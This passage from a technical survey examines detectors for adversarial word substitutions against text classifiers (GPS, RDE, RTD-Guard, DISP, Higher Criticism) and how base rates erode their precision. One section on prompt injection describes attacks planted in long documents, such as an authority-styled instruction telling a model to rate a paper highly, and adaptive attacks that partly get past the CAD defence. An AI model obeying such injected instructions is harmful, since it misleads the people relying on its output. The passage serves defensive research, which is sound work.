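GPS can only measure a reaction to an edit if the edited word is among the 20 it masks. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa as the target, the top 20 included over 80% of the changed words when the attack had changed between one and six. Twenty random words from a review of median length would include about 13%. This is good evidence that gradients can locate a few edits, but Tuck and Verma don't break down the accuracy of GPS's final decisions by number of edits.

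The word ranking was less reliable on IMDB, which the paper attributes to the longer texts there. Ranking quality also mattered less on IMDB. Across attacks, targets and ranking methods, better ranking correlated with higher accuracy on AG News (a rank correlation of 0.90) and Yelp (0.72), but the correlation on IMDB was weak (0.25) and could be due to chance. The general instability of altered texts may therefore contribute more to detection on IMDB than the edited words themselves.

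GPS always masks 20 words, so its computation grows with document length only because the input is longer. Masking only five gave more than 98% of the performance of masking 50. The averaging in e could become a problem in very long texts. If masking a word changed only that word's vector, the average over n tokens would shift by 1/n of the change. The cosine distance grows with the square of a small shift, so it would be 100 times smaller in a 1,000-token review than in a 100-token one. In practice, masking a word also changes the vectors of other words, which should make the decline less steep. Clean words would lose sensitivity too, so the contrast between clean and altered texts might remain.

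### Checking for unusual hidden representations with RDE

A detector can also use the target's internal state without masking anything. Before assigning a label, BERT condenses the text into a vector h of 768 numbers. Clean positive reviews tend to have similar vectors, as do clean negative ones. An attack that pushes a negative review just across the decision boundary can leave its vector far from that of a typical positive review.

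RDE (robust density estimation), the detector by Yoo and colleagues, measures how unusual the vector is. It takes the vectors of up to 8,000 clean texts from the target's training data, compresses each to 100 dimensions and fits a multivariate normal distribution for each label. The density of a new text is then proportional to

exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is now the compressed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the label that the target chose. RDE flags texts with low density. Because a few odd training texts could distort μ and Σ, it estimates them from the most tightly grouped half or so of the data. These precautions matter. Against TextFooler attacks on Yelp, with BERT as the target, a plain version had an AUC of 0.665 and RDE had 0.964.

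The vector h summarises the whole text, as does a discriminator's vector, which may lose the signal from five edits. But the target's training has made h respond strongly to words that affect the label, which in effect amplifies the edits. A successful attack also has to change h enough to flip the label.

The best evidence for this comes from the typing-error attack on BERT. Perplexity barely detected it in IMDB reviews, but RDE's AUC was 0.910 there and 0.909 on AG News. If the attack changed only one word per text, a single typo clearly altered BERT's features even in the longer IMDB reviews.

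RDE is weakest on the shortest texts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean texts, it caught 95.8% of TextFooler attacks on AG News and 96.6% on IMDB, but only 66.1% on SST-2. Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2's short sentences may be the cause. The other detectors they tested also did worse on SST-2 than on IMDB in most cases.

An attacker who knows about RDE can keep editing after the label flips to move the text further from the decision boundary. Yoo and colleagues made TextFooler continue until the target was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. RDE's AUC on IMDB fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT as the target and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. Detection by perplexity and FGWS improved because the attack had to change more words. An attacker who wants to make very few edits may therefore not be able to use this approach.

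Other detectors look at the distance from a text to its nearest neighbours instead of fitting a distribution. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, tested two of them. One calculates, for each of BERT's 12 layers,

LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹,

where r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours. A high value means that the neighbours are not packed closely around the text. The other combines several language models, using each to measure the distance to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. Both detectors outperformed FGWS against word substitutions and rephrasings in IMDB reviews, which averaged 262 words. But the word-level attack could make up to 102 changes per review, so these results concern long texts more than small numbers of edits.

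### Choosing suspicious words with RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, avoids GradMask's problem by selecting words that look out of place instead of words that matter to the target. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained on replaced-token detection. During that training, a second model masked about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text and filled the gaps with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learned to classify each token as original or replaced. This task is close to what a token-level detector does, but the training requires no adversarial examples.

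RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits the original and masked versions to the target, which takes two queries.
4. It flags the text if the target's confidence in its first answer changes by more than a set amount.

The score is

S = (p_c(x) − p_c(x_masked))²,

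where p_c is the target's probability for c, the label it gave the full text. The usual threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in probability.

In one AG News item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The target classifier's prediction changed from science and technology, with probability 0.97, to world news, with probability 0.54. RTD-Guard then masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and an unaltered "chief" in the headline, and the classifier returned to science and technology with probability 0.96. The probability of world news therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04, which gives a score of at least 0.25.

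RTD-Guard doesn't have to find every edit. Another attack changed 11 words in an item about Olympic cycling. RTD-Guard masked all or part of five of them and left the other six unmasked, including "decorating" in place of "medal". The masking still brought the probability of the sports label back to 0.98.

This tolerance should help with longer texts, where more ordinary words can score high enough to take one of the five places. In the earlier statistical model with five edits and m = 3, the five highest scores would include about 3.9 of the edits in a 100-token review, 2.8 in a 1,000-token review and 1.7 in a 10,000-token review. Real text contains more odd words than that model assumes, so these numbers may fall faster as length increases. ELECTRA, like BERT, accepts at most 512 tokens, so it would have to process a 1,000-token review in pieces.

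RTD-Guard rarely flags clean text, because a word must be both out of place and important to the target classifier to cause a false alarm. Masking five names or connecting words seldom changes the label of a film review. Names may matter more when the task is to identify the topic of a news item, but RTD-Guard does just as well on AG News.

How the method neutralises suspicious tokens makes little difference. Against TextFooler on AG News, the AUC was 0.984 with masking, 0.976 with deletion and 0.980 when a language model filled the gaps. Detection depends mostly on finding the right words, which larger versions of ELECTRA do somewhat better. Against BAE on AG News, the AUC rose from 0.952 with the smallest version to 0.978 with the largest.

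### How much accuracy is lost on longer reviews

Zhu and colleagues compared four of these detectors on the benchmark they had used for perplexity and FGWS. The table gives the AUC, with median lengths in brackets.

| Detector | Attack | AG News (44) | Yelp (152) | IMDB (161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | TextFooler | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| WDR | TextFooler | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| GradMask | TextFooler | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.960 |
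| RTD-Guard | TextFooler | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| RDE | BAE | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| WDR | BAE | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.957 |
| GradMask | BAE | 0.945 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| RTD-Guard | BAE | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.981 |

These detectors perform almost as well on texts of 161 words as on texts of 44, whereas perplexity did much worse against TextFooler on the longer reviews. They also detect BAE's fluent substitutions well. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean texts, RTD-Guard catches 98% of BAE attacks on IMDB, about four times as many as perplexity. RTD-Guard has the highest AUC in nearly every combination of attack and dataset, though RDE does better against TF-adj on IMDB (0.980 against 0.965).

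These results are all for attacks on BERT, but *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* reports tests with four targets. When the target was BERT, WDR's accuracy on IMDB was within about two percentage points of its accuracy on AG News. When the target was ALBERT (a lighter version of BERT) or either of two older kinds of network, WDR was 4 to 13 points less accurate on IMDB. MLMD was also less accurate on IMDB in 15 of the 16 combinations of target and attack. MLMD's division by length can't be the main reason, because WDR has no such division and shows a similar pattern. Some targets may give less secure answers on long reviews, which would make their answers on clean reviews more fragile.

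Even the longer reviews are fairly short, and TextFooler probably changed more than five words in a typical one. A 1,000-token document with five edits would be much longer and have a much lower edit rate. The results support the idea that unchanged text does little to dilute the target classifier's reaction to the edits, but they don't show how far this holds as documents get longer and edits sparser.

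### When the target gives no useful signal

GradMask, RDE and GPS need access to the target classifier's internals. A platform protecting its own classifier has this access, but a company that rents one through an online service usually doesn't. WDR needs only the output scores, but it has to query the classifier once for every word. RTD-Guard needs only two queries. It was also the fastest detector in Zhu and colleagues' timing test, taking 35.3 seconds for the 2,444 news items, compared with 63.9 for RDE and 168.3 for GradMask. However, it requires a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

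The experiments also leave out failed attacks. Tuck and Verma excluded every altered text that didn't fool the target, and the main tests on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark do the same. For careful attacks, this removes most attempts. TF-adj fooled BERT on only 11% of IMDB reviews, so the detection results don't cover the other 89%. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts, RDE's AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj but changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, which fail less often.

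A failed attack does not change the target classifier's answer, and some failed attacks are almost identical to the clean text. A platform may still want to know that someone is testing its defences. The same text may also succeed against another classifier, and a detector that uses features from only the first one could miss it.

Features taken from the target don't help detect an edit meant to mislead a reader. Suppose the target sorts news articles by topic, and someone changes the number of casualties in a long article about a war. The topic is the same with either number, so the target gives the same label. WDR finds no word whose removal flips the label, and RDE scores the hidden representation as normal. ELECTRA might mark the number as out of place, but RTD-Guard would mask it, find that the target's confidence had not changed, and not flag the article.

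## Scoring parts of a document and combining the scores

When the target classifier gives no useful signal, as with the changed casualty figure, a detector has to find the edit in the text itself. A single score for the whole document tends to dilute the evidence of a small edit. The detector can instead score small parts of the document separately, such as tokens, sentences or fixed-length segments, and then combine the scores. This can preserve strong evidence from a single odd word, but each extra part is another chance for a false alarm.

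### Labelling individual tokens

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, an early defence with a token-level detector. This detector, called the "perturbation discriminator", uses BERT to compute a vector for each token in context, and a simple classifier then labels the token as altered or unaltered. For each flagged token, a second model estimates the vector of a word that would fit the position. DISP replaces the token with the word whose vector is closest to that estimate, then passes the repaired text to the target classifier.

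The researchers trained the discriminator on attacks that inserted, deleted or swapped letters, or replaced a word with a random word or one with a similar vector. They tested it on SST-2 sentences, which average 19 words, and IMDB reviews, which average 262. The table compares it with an ordinary spelling corrector. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that were altered, and recall is the true positive rate for tokens.

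| Detector and attack | SST-2 precision | SST-2 recall | IMDB precision | IMDB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector, inserted letters | 51% | 94% | 4% | 94% |
| DISP, inserted letters | 97% | 89% | 92% | 51% |
| DISP, random words | 84% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| DISP, similar words | 48% | 55% | 20% | 21% |

The spelling corrector finds 94% of the misspellings in both collections. But on IMDB, 96 of every 100 words it flags are words the attack did not touch, because a long review contains many other words that the corrector would change.

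DISP misses far more altered words in the long IMDB reviews than in SST-2. When words are replaced with similar ones, its recall falls from 55% on SST-2 to 21% on IMDB, while its false flags rise only from about 0.6 to 0.8 per altered word. Some IMDB reviews exceed BERT's input limit, which may explain part of the drop in recall. The rest could come from the imbalance between altered and unaltered tokens.

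With five altered tokens in 1,000, a classifier that labels every token as unaltered is right 99.5% of the time. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible should flag a token only if it is more likely to be altered than not, so the token's score must be at least 199 times as likely for an altered token as for an unaltered one. In the earlier statistical model with m = 3, the threshold is then 3.26, which catches 40% of the edited tokens and flags about 0.5 unaltered tokens per document. In a 100-token review with five edits, the required ratio is only 19 and the threshold drops to 2.48, which catches 70% of the edited tokens and flags 0.6 unaltered ones. DISP shows the same pattern of steady false flags and falling recall.

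Developers can offset the imbalance by giving errors on altered tokens more weight during training. If each of these errors counts 199 times as much, the threshold in the long review falls to 1.5. The detector then finds 93% of the altered tokens but also flags about 66 unaltered ones. Weighting can stop a model from ignoring the rare altered tokens, but it doesn't make them easier to distinguish from unaltered ones.

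These errors matter less for DISP, which is meant to repair texts, because a wrongly replaced word seldom changes the sentiment of a long review. On altered IMDB reviews, the target classifier was right 85.7% of the time without DISP and 93.1% with it, close to the 94.3% it achieved on clean reviews. False flags matter more for a detector that must combine the token scores to decide whether someone tampered with the review.

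### Average, maximum or count

The table compares the average and the maximum with a third way of combining token scores, which is to count the scores above a threshold. It applies all three to a 1,000-token review, with each method set to flag 5% of clean reviews. The second column shows the running example, and the third shows a case with four times as many edits, each half as conspicuous.

| Rule | Five edits, m = 3 | Twenty edits, m = 1.5 |
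|---|---|---|
| Average | 12% | 24% |
| Maximum | 67% | 20% |
| Count | 67% | 32% |

For the five conspicuous edits, the count rule flags reviews with at least two tokens scoring above 3.39. For the twenty fainter ones, it flags reviews with at least eleven tokens scoring above 2.5. The maximum works badly for the fainter edits because few of them score higher than the most unusual clean token. Counting does better, but the best threshold depends on how many edits there are and how conspicuous they are, which the defender doesn't know.

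Higher Criticism, the method that reaches the theoretical detection boundary without this knowledge, tries many thresholds. It first converts each part's score into a p-value, the probability that an unaltered part would score at least as high. Kashtan and Kipnis use this version, where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest of n p-values:

HCⱼ = √n · (j/n − p₍ⱼ₎) / √((j/n)(1 − j/n))

If the document is clean, about 1% of its parts should have p-values of 0.01 or less, about 2% should have p-values of 0.02 or less, and so on. HCⱼ is the observed share, j/n, minus the expected share, p₍ⱼ₎, divided by roughly the standard deviation of that difference. The final score, HC*, is the largest HCⱼ among the smallest p-values, in this case the lowest quarter.

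Suppose a document has 50 sentences, and these are its seven smallest p-values:

| j | p₍ⱼ₎ | j/n | HCⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 2.28 |
| 7 | 0.160 | 0.14 | −0.41 |

If the remaining values are unremarkable, HC* is 2.28. Kashtan and Kipnis's simulations put the 5% threshold for about 50 independent sentences near 2.1, so the test flags the document. No single sentence would justify the flag, because with 50 sentences the smallest p-value would have to be about 0.001, and here it is 0.004. But six sentences have p-values of 0.015 or less, while a clean document would have 0.75 such sentences on average. The peak at j = 6 also gives a list of six sentences to check.

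### Finding edited sentences in machine-written articles

Kashtan and Kipnis first tested this method by inserting human-written sentences into machine-written articles on the same topic. They turned each sentence's average surprise into a p-value by comparing it with that of machine-written sentences of the same length. The test had some power even in articles with only 50 sentences, 10% of them human-written. Power generally rose with article length, but the share of inserted sentences stayed fixed, so longer articles contained more of them.

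They also compared Higher Criticism with using only the smallest p-value and with a classifier trained on a single vector for the whole article. The test documents were Wikipedia-style articles with sentences from the real Wikipedia inserted. Higher Criticism was the most accurate at every edit rate and clearly beat the whole-article classifier. Classifiers trained on word frequencies failed completely. This is good evidence for scoring parts of a document when the edits are whole sentences.

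In a more realistic experiment, a human editor added, rephrased or removed sentences in 18 machine-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. The edited version always had a higher HC* than the original, but a detector normally has no original for comparison. At the 5% threshold, with GPT-2 measuring surprise, the test flagged six of the 18 edited articles and none of the originals. With a newer model, Phi-2, it flagged 12 edited articles and three originals. With both models, it missed the article with the lowest edit rate, a biography of Chekhov.

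Using the smallest p-value alone flagged none of the 18 edited articles, but the test was unfair because the researchers had only around 100 reference sentences for most sentence lengths. Few p-values could therefore fall below about 0.01, and flagging an article of this size requires one near 0.001. A small reference collection affects Higher Criticism less because it can combine several moderately small p-values.

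A synonym swap leaves much less evidence in a sentence than a new author does. In the earlier perplexity example, a substituted word had a surprise of 9 instead of 3. In a 20-token sentence, that substitution would raise the average surprise by 0.3, or about two-thirds of the standard deviation between sentences. Roughly a quarter of unaltered sentences would score at least that far above the mean.

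### False alarms from many segments

The simplest way to combine segment scores is to flag a document if any of its segments looks suspicious. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean segments. If each document has 50 segments with independent scores, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, of clean documents. Lowering that rate to 5% would require a threshold that flags only about one clean segment in 1,000, and this stricter threshold would make the detector miss more edits.

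Segments from one document are rarely independent, because they share an author, a topic and a style. Suppose one writer in ten has a style that triggers false alarms, so the detector flags 10% of that writer's segments and none of anyone else's. The average false-alarm rate is still 1% per segment, but the alarms fall on fewer documents, so the detector flags only about 10% of clean documents.

This kind of dependence causes more false alarms under a rule that requires several flags. If segments were independent, 1.4% of clean documents would have three or more flagged segments, but with the unusual writers, 8.9% would. Higher Criticism also tests for an excess of suspicious segments, so it can flag an unusual writer as an attacker. Dependence between neighbouring sentences alone has little effect on the thresholds for Higher Criticism, according to theoretical work that Kashtan and Kipnis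 cite.

Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, show how serious the problem can be in practice. They took full-length biomedical papers and replaced some paragraphs with text from GPT-2. Their paragraph detector, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, was right about 94% of paragraphs in a balanced test. To score a whole paper, they combined the probabilities sᵢ that each paragraph was machine-written:

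P = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If the probabilities are accurate and independent, P is the chance that at least one paragraph is machine-written. But small errors accumulate, so fifty paragraphs with a probability of 2% each give P = 64%, although none looks suspicious.

This rule caught at least 99% of the tampered papers, but its precision was only 55–56%. Since half of the test papers were untouched, this implies a false positive rate of about 80%. Precision would be even lower if tampering were rare. The detector made most of its mistakes on short paragraphs, so the researchers tried ignoring paragraphs under 1,000 characters. By the same calculation, this reduced the false positive rate to about 4%. However, the rule then caught only 37% of papers with one replaced paragraph, because in 64% of them that paragraph was below the cutoff.

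Rodriguez and colleagues also ranked papers by the share of paragraphs that the detector flagged. When about half of the paragraphs in each tampered paper were machine-written, 98 of the top 100 papers were tampered. When only one paragraph was machine-written, the number fell to 57, compared with an average of 50 for a random ranking. Replacing one paragraph hardly changes the flagged share in a long paper.

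### Segment length and scattered edits

Longer segments give the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but they mix each edit with more unaltered text. The best length depends on whether the edits are close together. The table shows the chance of detecting five edits with m = 3 in 1,000 tokens. The detector averages the token scores in each segment, takes the highest average and flags 5% of clean documents. For segments of 5, 20 and 100 tokens, the "scattered" column assumes that every edit is in a different segment. The last column assumes that the five edits are next to each other and don't cross a segment boundary.

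| Segment length (tokens) | Number of segments | Scattered edits | Adjacent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 200 | 12% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 50 | 8% | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12% | 12% |

When the edits are adjacent, scoring segments as long as the altered passage makes detection almost certain. When they are scattered, scoring segments of 20 or 100 tokens works worse than averaging over the whole document, because each segment contains a single edit whose score is averaged with those of unchanged tokens, and having more segments requires a higher threshold. Scoring individual tokens works much better in this model, but the advantage is smaller in real writing, where very high scores are more common.

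A trained segment classifier could do better than these figures because it doesn't have to average its tokens. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that their paragraph detector also lost accuracy when segments mixed altered and original text. They split the papers into blocks of five sentences, ignoring the real paragraph breaks. The detector caught 95% of blocks with five machine-written sentences, 66% of those with four and 33% of those with three. For papers with a single replaced paragraph, the share caught fell from 99% to 79%. Replacing single words or phrases would leave far less altered text in each block, and the researchers left such attacks to future work.

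A detector can also try several segment lengths. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this in *TextSeal* to find watermarked text inside longer documents. They placed a 400-token watermarked passage in ordinary Wikipedia text and increased the total length. Beyond 4,000 tokens, a test on the whole document no longer found the watermark at the 1% significance level. A local search still found it at 12,000 tokens (p < 0.0001), where the passage made up 3.3% of the document.

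The search uses overlapping windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each starting half a window after the last. This gives about 960 windows in a document of 12,000 tokens. To allow for so many chances of a false alarm, the researchers multiply the best window's p-value by the number of windows. They also multiply it by three because the detector chooses among tests on the whole document, the best window and several windows together. The total factor is about 2,900. A 400-token passage can still be significant after this correction because its evidence is all in one place.

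Splitting the passage makes the correction much larger. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search still worked when the researchers divided the 400 watermarked tokens into two or three fragments, but it deteriorated with five fragments of about 80 tokens each. Such a document has around 640 windows and about 880 billion ways to choose five of them, so the combined evidence has to be very strong. Five altered words would be five fragments of one token each, far shorter than the smallest window.

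TextSeal's secret key determines each token's score, so its developers know how scores should behave in unmarked text and can calculate the correction precisely. Edit detectors lack this advantage because there is no such formula for how unusual the words in a restaurant review, for example, should be. Even for watermarks, Hong, Chen and Yu (2026) caution in *Signature filtering* that methods using the highest-scoring window need new false-positive calibration for each watermark and setting.

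### Inserted instructions in sentences and long documents

Prompt injection tests these ideas on documents that language models read in practice. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes CAD, which labels each sentence as malicious or harmless and removes the ones it labels malicious. A false alarm therefore removes only one sentence, whereas a document-level detector might reject the whole text.

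CAD gives its classifier two vectors for each sentence. The first represents the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the vector for the user's request and the whole document:

difference = φ(request and document) − φ(request and document without the sentence),

where φ is a language model that turns text into a vector. A sentence that fits the request and its surroundings should produce a different kind of change from an instruction to send someone money. Malicious sentences are rare, so the developers weight the two classes in inverse proportion to their frequency.

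They tested CAD with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and banking software. On the AgentDojo benchmark, standard attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time without a defence and never with CAD. When an attack program could use the defended agent's responses to rewrite each instruction over six attempts, the success rate was 8.0%. But CAD also removed useful text. When there was no attack, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks with CAD and 65.8% without it.

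On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complicated tasks, CAD completed 36.7% of tasks when there was no attack, but only 16.7% when it ignored the surrounding sentences. Slightly fewer attacks also succeeded without that context, so the context helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Context might also help with odd words, since a technical term looks less suspicious in a technical review. However, a synonym swap usually leaves a sentence that still fits the document. CAD's developers acknowledge that even an instruction woven into a relevant sentence is a problem, because CAD can only remove the whole sentence.

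The results are much worse in LongPIBench, where Liu and colleagues tested nine other detectors on inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The inputs were scientific papers, CVs, email threads and software code, with 100 synthetic documents of each kind. The attack was a passage written as if by someone in authority. For papers, it was an instruction of about 130 words for the language model to give a high rating. The table shows the range of error rates across the four kinds of document.

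| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

Four detectors either flagged every document or flagged none, which makes them useless at these lengths. The main exception was PIShield, which flagged no clean documents and missed only 13% of attacks on software code, but missed 85% of attacks in email threads. Tests on real documents gave similarly extreme results. Dilution or truncation could explain why some detectors miss every attack, but neither readily explains why others flag every clean document. Those detectors may respond to length itself, as some seemed to do with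 the contract passages.

Liu and colleagues then split each input into segments and flagged the whole input if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and larger segments did the opposite. No detector had an acceptable balance at any segment size. This is consistent with the earlier calculation. A 10,000-token document contains 100 segments of 100 tokens, so even a detector that flags only 1% of clean segments would flag 63% of clean documents if the segments were independent. A stricter threshold would help only if inserted instructions scored higher than almost all clean segments.

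Another LongPIBench experiment kept the paper and the inserted instruction the same and varied how much of the paper surrounded the instruction. The defence was PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the inserted text after a detector has flagged the input. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time when the input contained only the abstract, 19% with two more sections and 45% with the full paper. Extra text made this defence less effective, although Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of dilution from that of the instruction's position. An inserted instruction is an easier target for segment scoring than five scattered synonyms, because one well-placed segment can contain all of it.

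## Rare attacks, thresholds and false alarms

Even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be wrong about most of the documents it flags, because clean documents usually far outnumber altered ones. RTD-Guard, which masks out-of-place words and measures how the target model's output changes, caught 98.5% of TextFooler attacks on IMDB reviews at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean reviews. At that threshold, 91% of its flags would be correct if attackers had altered half of all reviews, but only about 1% would be correct if they had altered one review in 1,000.

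### How the base rate affects precision

Let π be the base rate, the share of incoming documents that attackers have altered. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Of all documents, a share πt is both altered and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is clean but flagged. Bayes' rule then gives the detector's precision, the probability that a flagged document is altered:

P(altered | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

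Suppose a site receives 100,000 reviews a day, 100 of them altered. RTD-Guard would flag 98 or 99 of the altered reviews, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones.

The table gives precision at several base rates. The last two columns assume that the detector still catches 98.5% of attacks at a stricter threshold, which is optimistic.

| Share of documents altered | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
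| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The calculation is simpler with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. When a document is flagged, the odds that it is altered rise by a factor of t/f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For RTD-Guard at this threshold, t/f is 9.85. If one document in 1,000 is altered, the odds start at 1 to 999. For half of the flags to be right, t/f has to be 999, so f must be 0.985/999, or about 0.1%. Catching the remaining 1.5% of attacks would hardly help, because it would raise t/f only from 9.85 to 10. If a stricter threshold halved the true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05%.

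### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000) made this argument well known in computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and credited the underlying idea to earlier work by Matthews. An intrusion detection system searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the system recognised every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right.

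People also stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggesting that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half of its warnings are false. By that standard, a false positive rate of 0.1% is still too high when one document in 1,000 is altered. The rate would have to be about 0.01% for 90% of the flags to be right.

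Several intrusion detectors with published test results had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than Axelsson's scenario allowed, although a few came close to the limit. Axelsson also expected the base rate of intrusions to fall, because faster computers would produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions.

### Correcting probabilities after balanced training

Developers often train a discriminator on equal numbers of clean and altered texts. If one class is smaller, they may repeat its examples until the numbers match, as Asthana and colleagues did for TCAB. This stops the discriminator from ignoring the smaller class, but its probabilities then apply to a population where half the documents are altered.

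If those probabilities are accurate for the training mix, a simple correction adapts them to the true base rate. Let p be the discriminator's probability that a document is altered, and π₀ the altered share in training. Then

true odds = p/(1 − p) × π/(1 − π) × (1 − π₀)/π₀.

With balanced training, the last factor is 1. Suppose the discriminator gives a review a probability p of 99% of being altered, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one review in 1,000 is altered, the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. At that base rate, a review is more likely altered than clean only if p is above 99.9%.

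The correction can't make the discriminator better at telling altered texts from clean ones. It changes every score but keeps their order, so the AUC and the true positive rate at any given false positive rate stay the same. Any clean review that scored higher than most altered ones still does. Repeating training examples also adds no information about rare kinds of clean text.

The correction also depends on an estimate of π, which may be poor. If that estimate is ten times too high, so are the corrected odds. The correction also assumes that only the proportions differ between training and use, so it won't help if real attackers make different kinds of edits from those in the training data.

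### Why AUC and the 10% threshold are not enough

The AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to it. Suppose 0.5% of clean reviews, perhaps parodies or reviews full of slang, score higher than every altered review, and the rest score lower than every altered review. The AUC is then 0.995, and the detector catches every attack at a false positive rate of 10% but none at 0.1%. If one review in 1,000 is altered, no threshold gives a precision above 17%.

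RTD-Guard's published results are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the scores of clean and altered reviews were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUC of 0.983 on these attacks would imply that it catches 46% of them at that rate. Under the same assumption, its true positive rate of 98.5% at a 10% false positive rate would imply 64%. The two estimates disagree, so the assumption does not fit well, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

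The convention of a 10% false positive rate in this literature comes partly from Yoo and colleagues, who fixed the rate at that level in all their experiments. They noted that the right threshold depends on the application and hoped the standard would become stricter as the field developed. Four years later, Zhu and colleagues still used 10%, which they described as "a low false-alarm constraint", and reported no results at lower rates.

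Yoo and colleagues also tested their detector, RDE, on unequal classes. In the test with TF-adj attacks on IMDB reviews, there was roughly one altered review for every nine clean ones. RDE's AUC and true positive rate were almost the same as in the balanced test, but its F1 score fell from 95.0 to 73.7. Because F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, this drop implies that precision fell from about 91% to 59%. On AG News, where TF-adj succeeds less often and altered texts were rarer still, the F1 score was 47.4. That implies a precision of about 31%, even though the AUC was 0.966.

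A few studies have used lower false positive rates. Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS, which replaces rare words and measures how much the target model's output changes, at rates of about 1% and 5%. Across both rates and four attacks on RoBERTa, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews, and between 31.7% and 67.2% of altered SST-2 sentences. They considered this a useful share of attacks without too many false alarms. But if one document in 1,000 is altered, only about 8% of the documents FGWS flags would be altered ones, even if it caught 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

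Researchers who detect machine-written text also report results at a 1% false-alarm rate. In one comparison in *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), two detectors that needed no training examples, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught about 75% and 74% of machine-written texts at that rate, and several trained detectors caught over 90%. These results may not carry over to a few changed words, because a machine-written text contains evidence of its origin throughout. No published test of detectors for word substitutions seems to use a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%.

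### How many clean documents a test needs

Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate takes many clean documents. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean documents is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So if a detector flags none of about 3,000 clean documents, its developers can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because showing that the rate is below f takes about 3/f documents.

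A single false alarm raises the number of documents required to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 documents without a false alarm only 22% of the time.

Yoo and colleagues used at most 2,000 altered texts per test on IMDB and AG News, with roughly as many clean ones. If a detector raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean texts, that would only show that its false alarm rate is below 0.15%. The full test collections are much larger, with 25,000 original reviews in IMDB and 38,000 in Yelp. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 25 of the IMDB reviews, so researchers could roughly estimate a rate this low without creating any new attacks.

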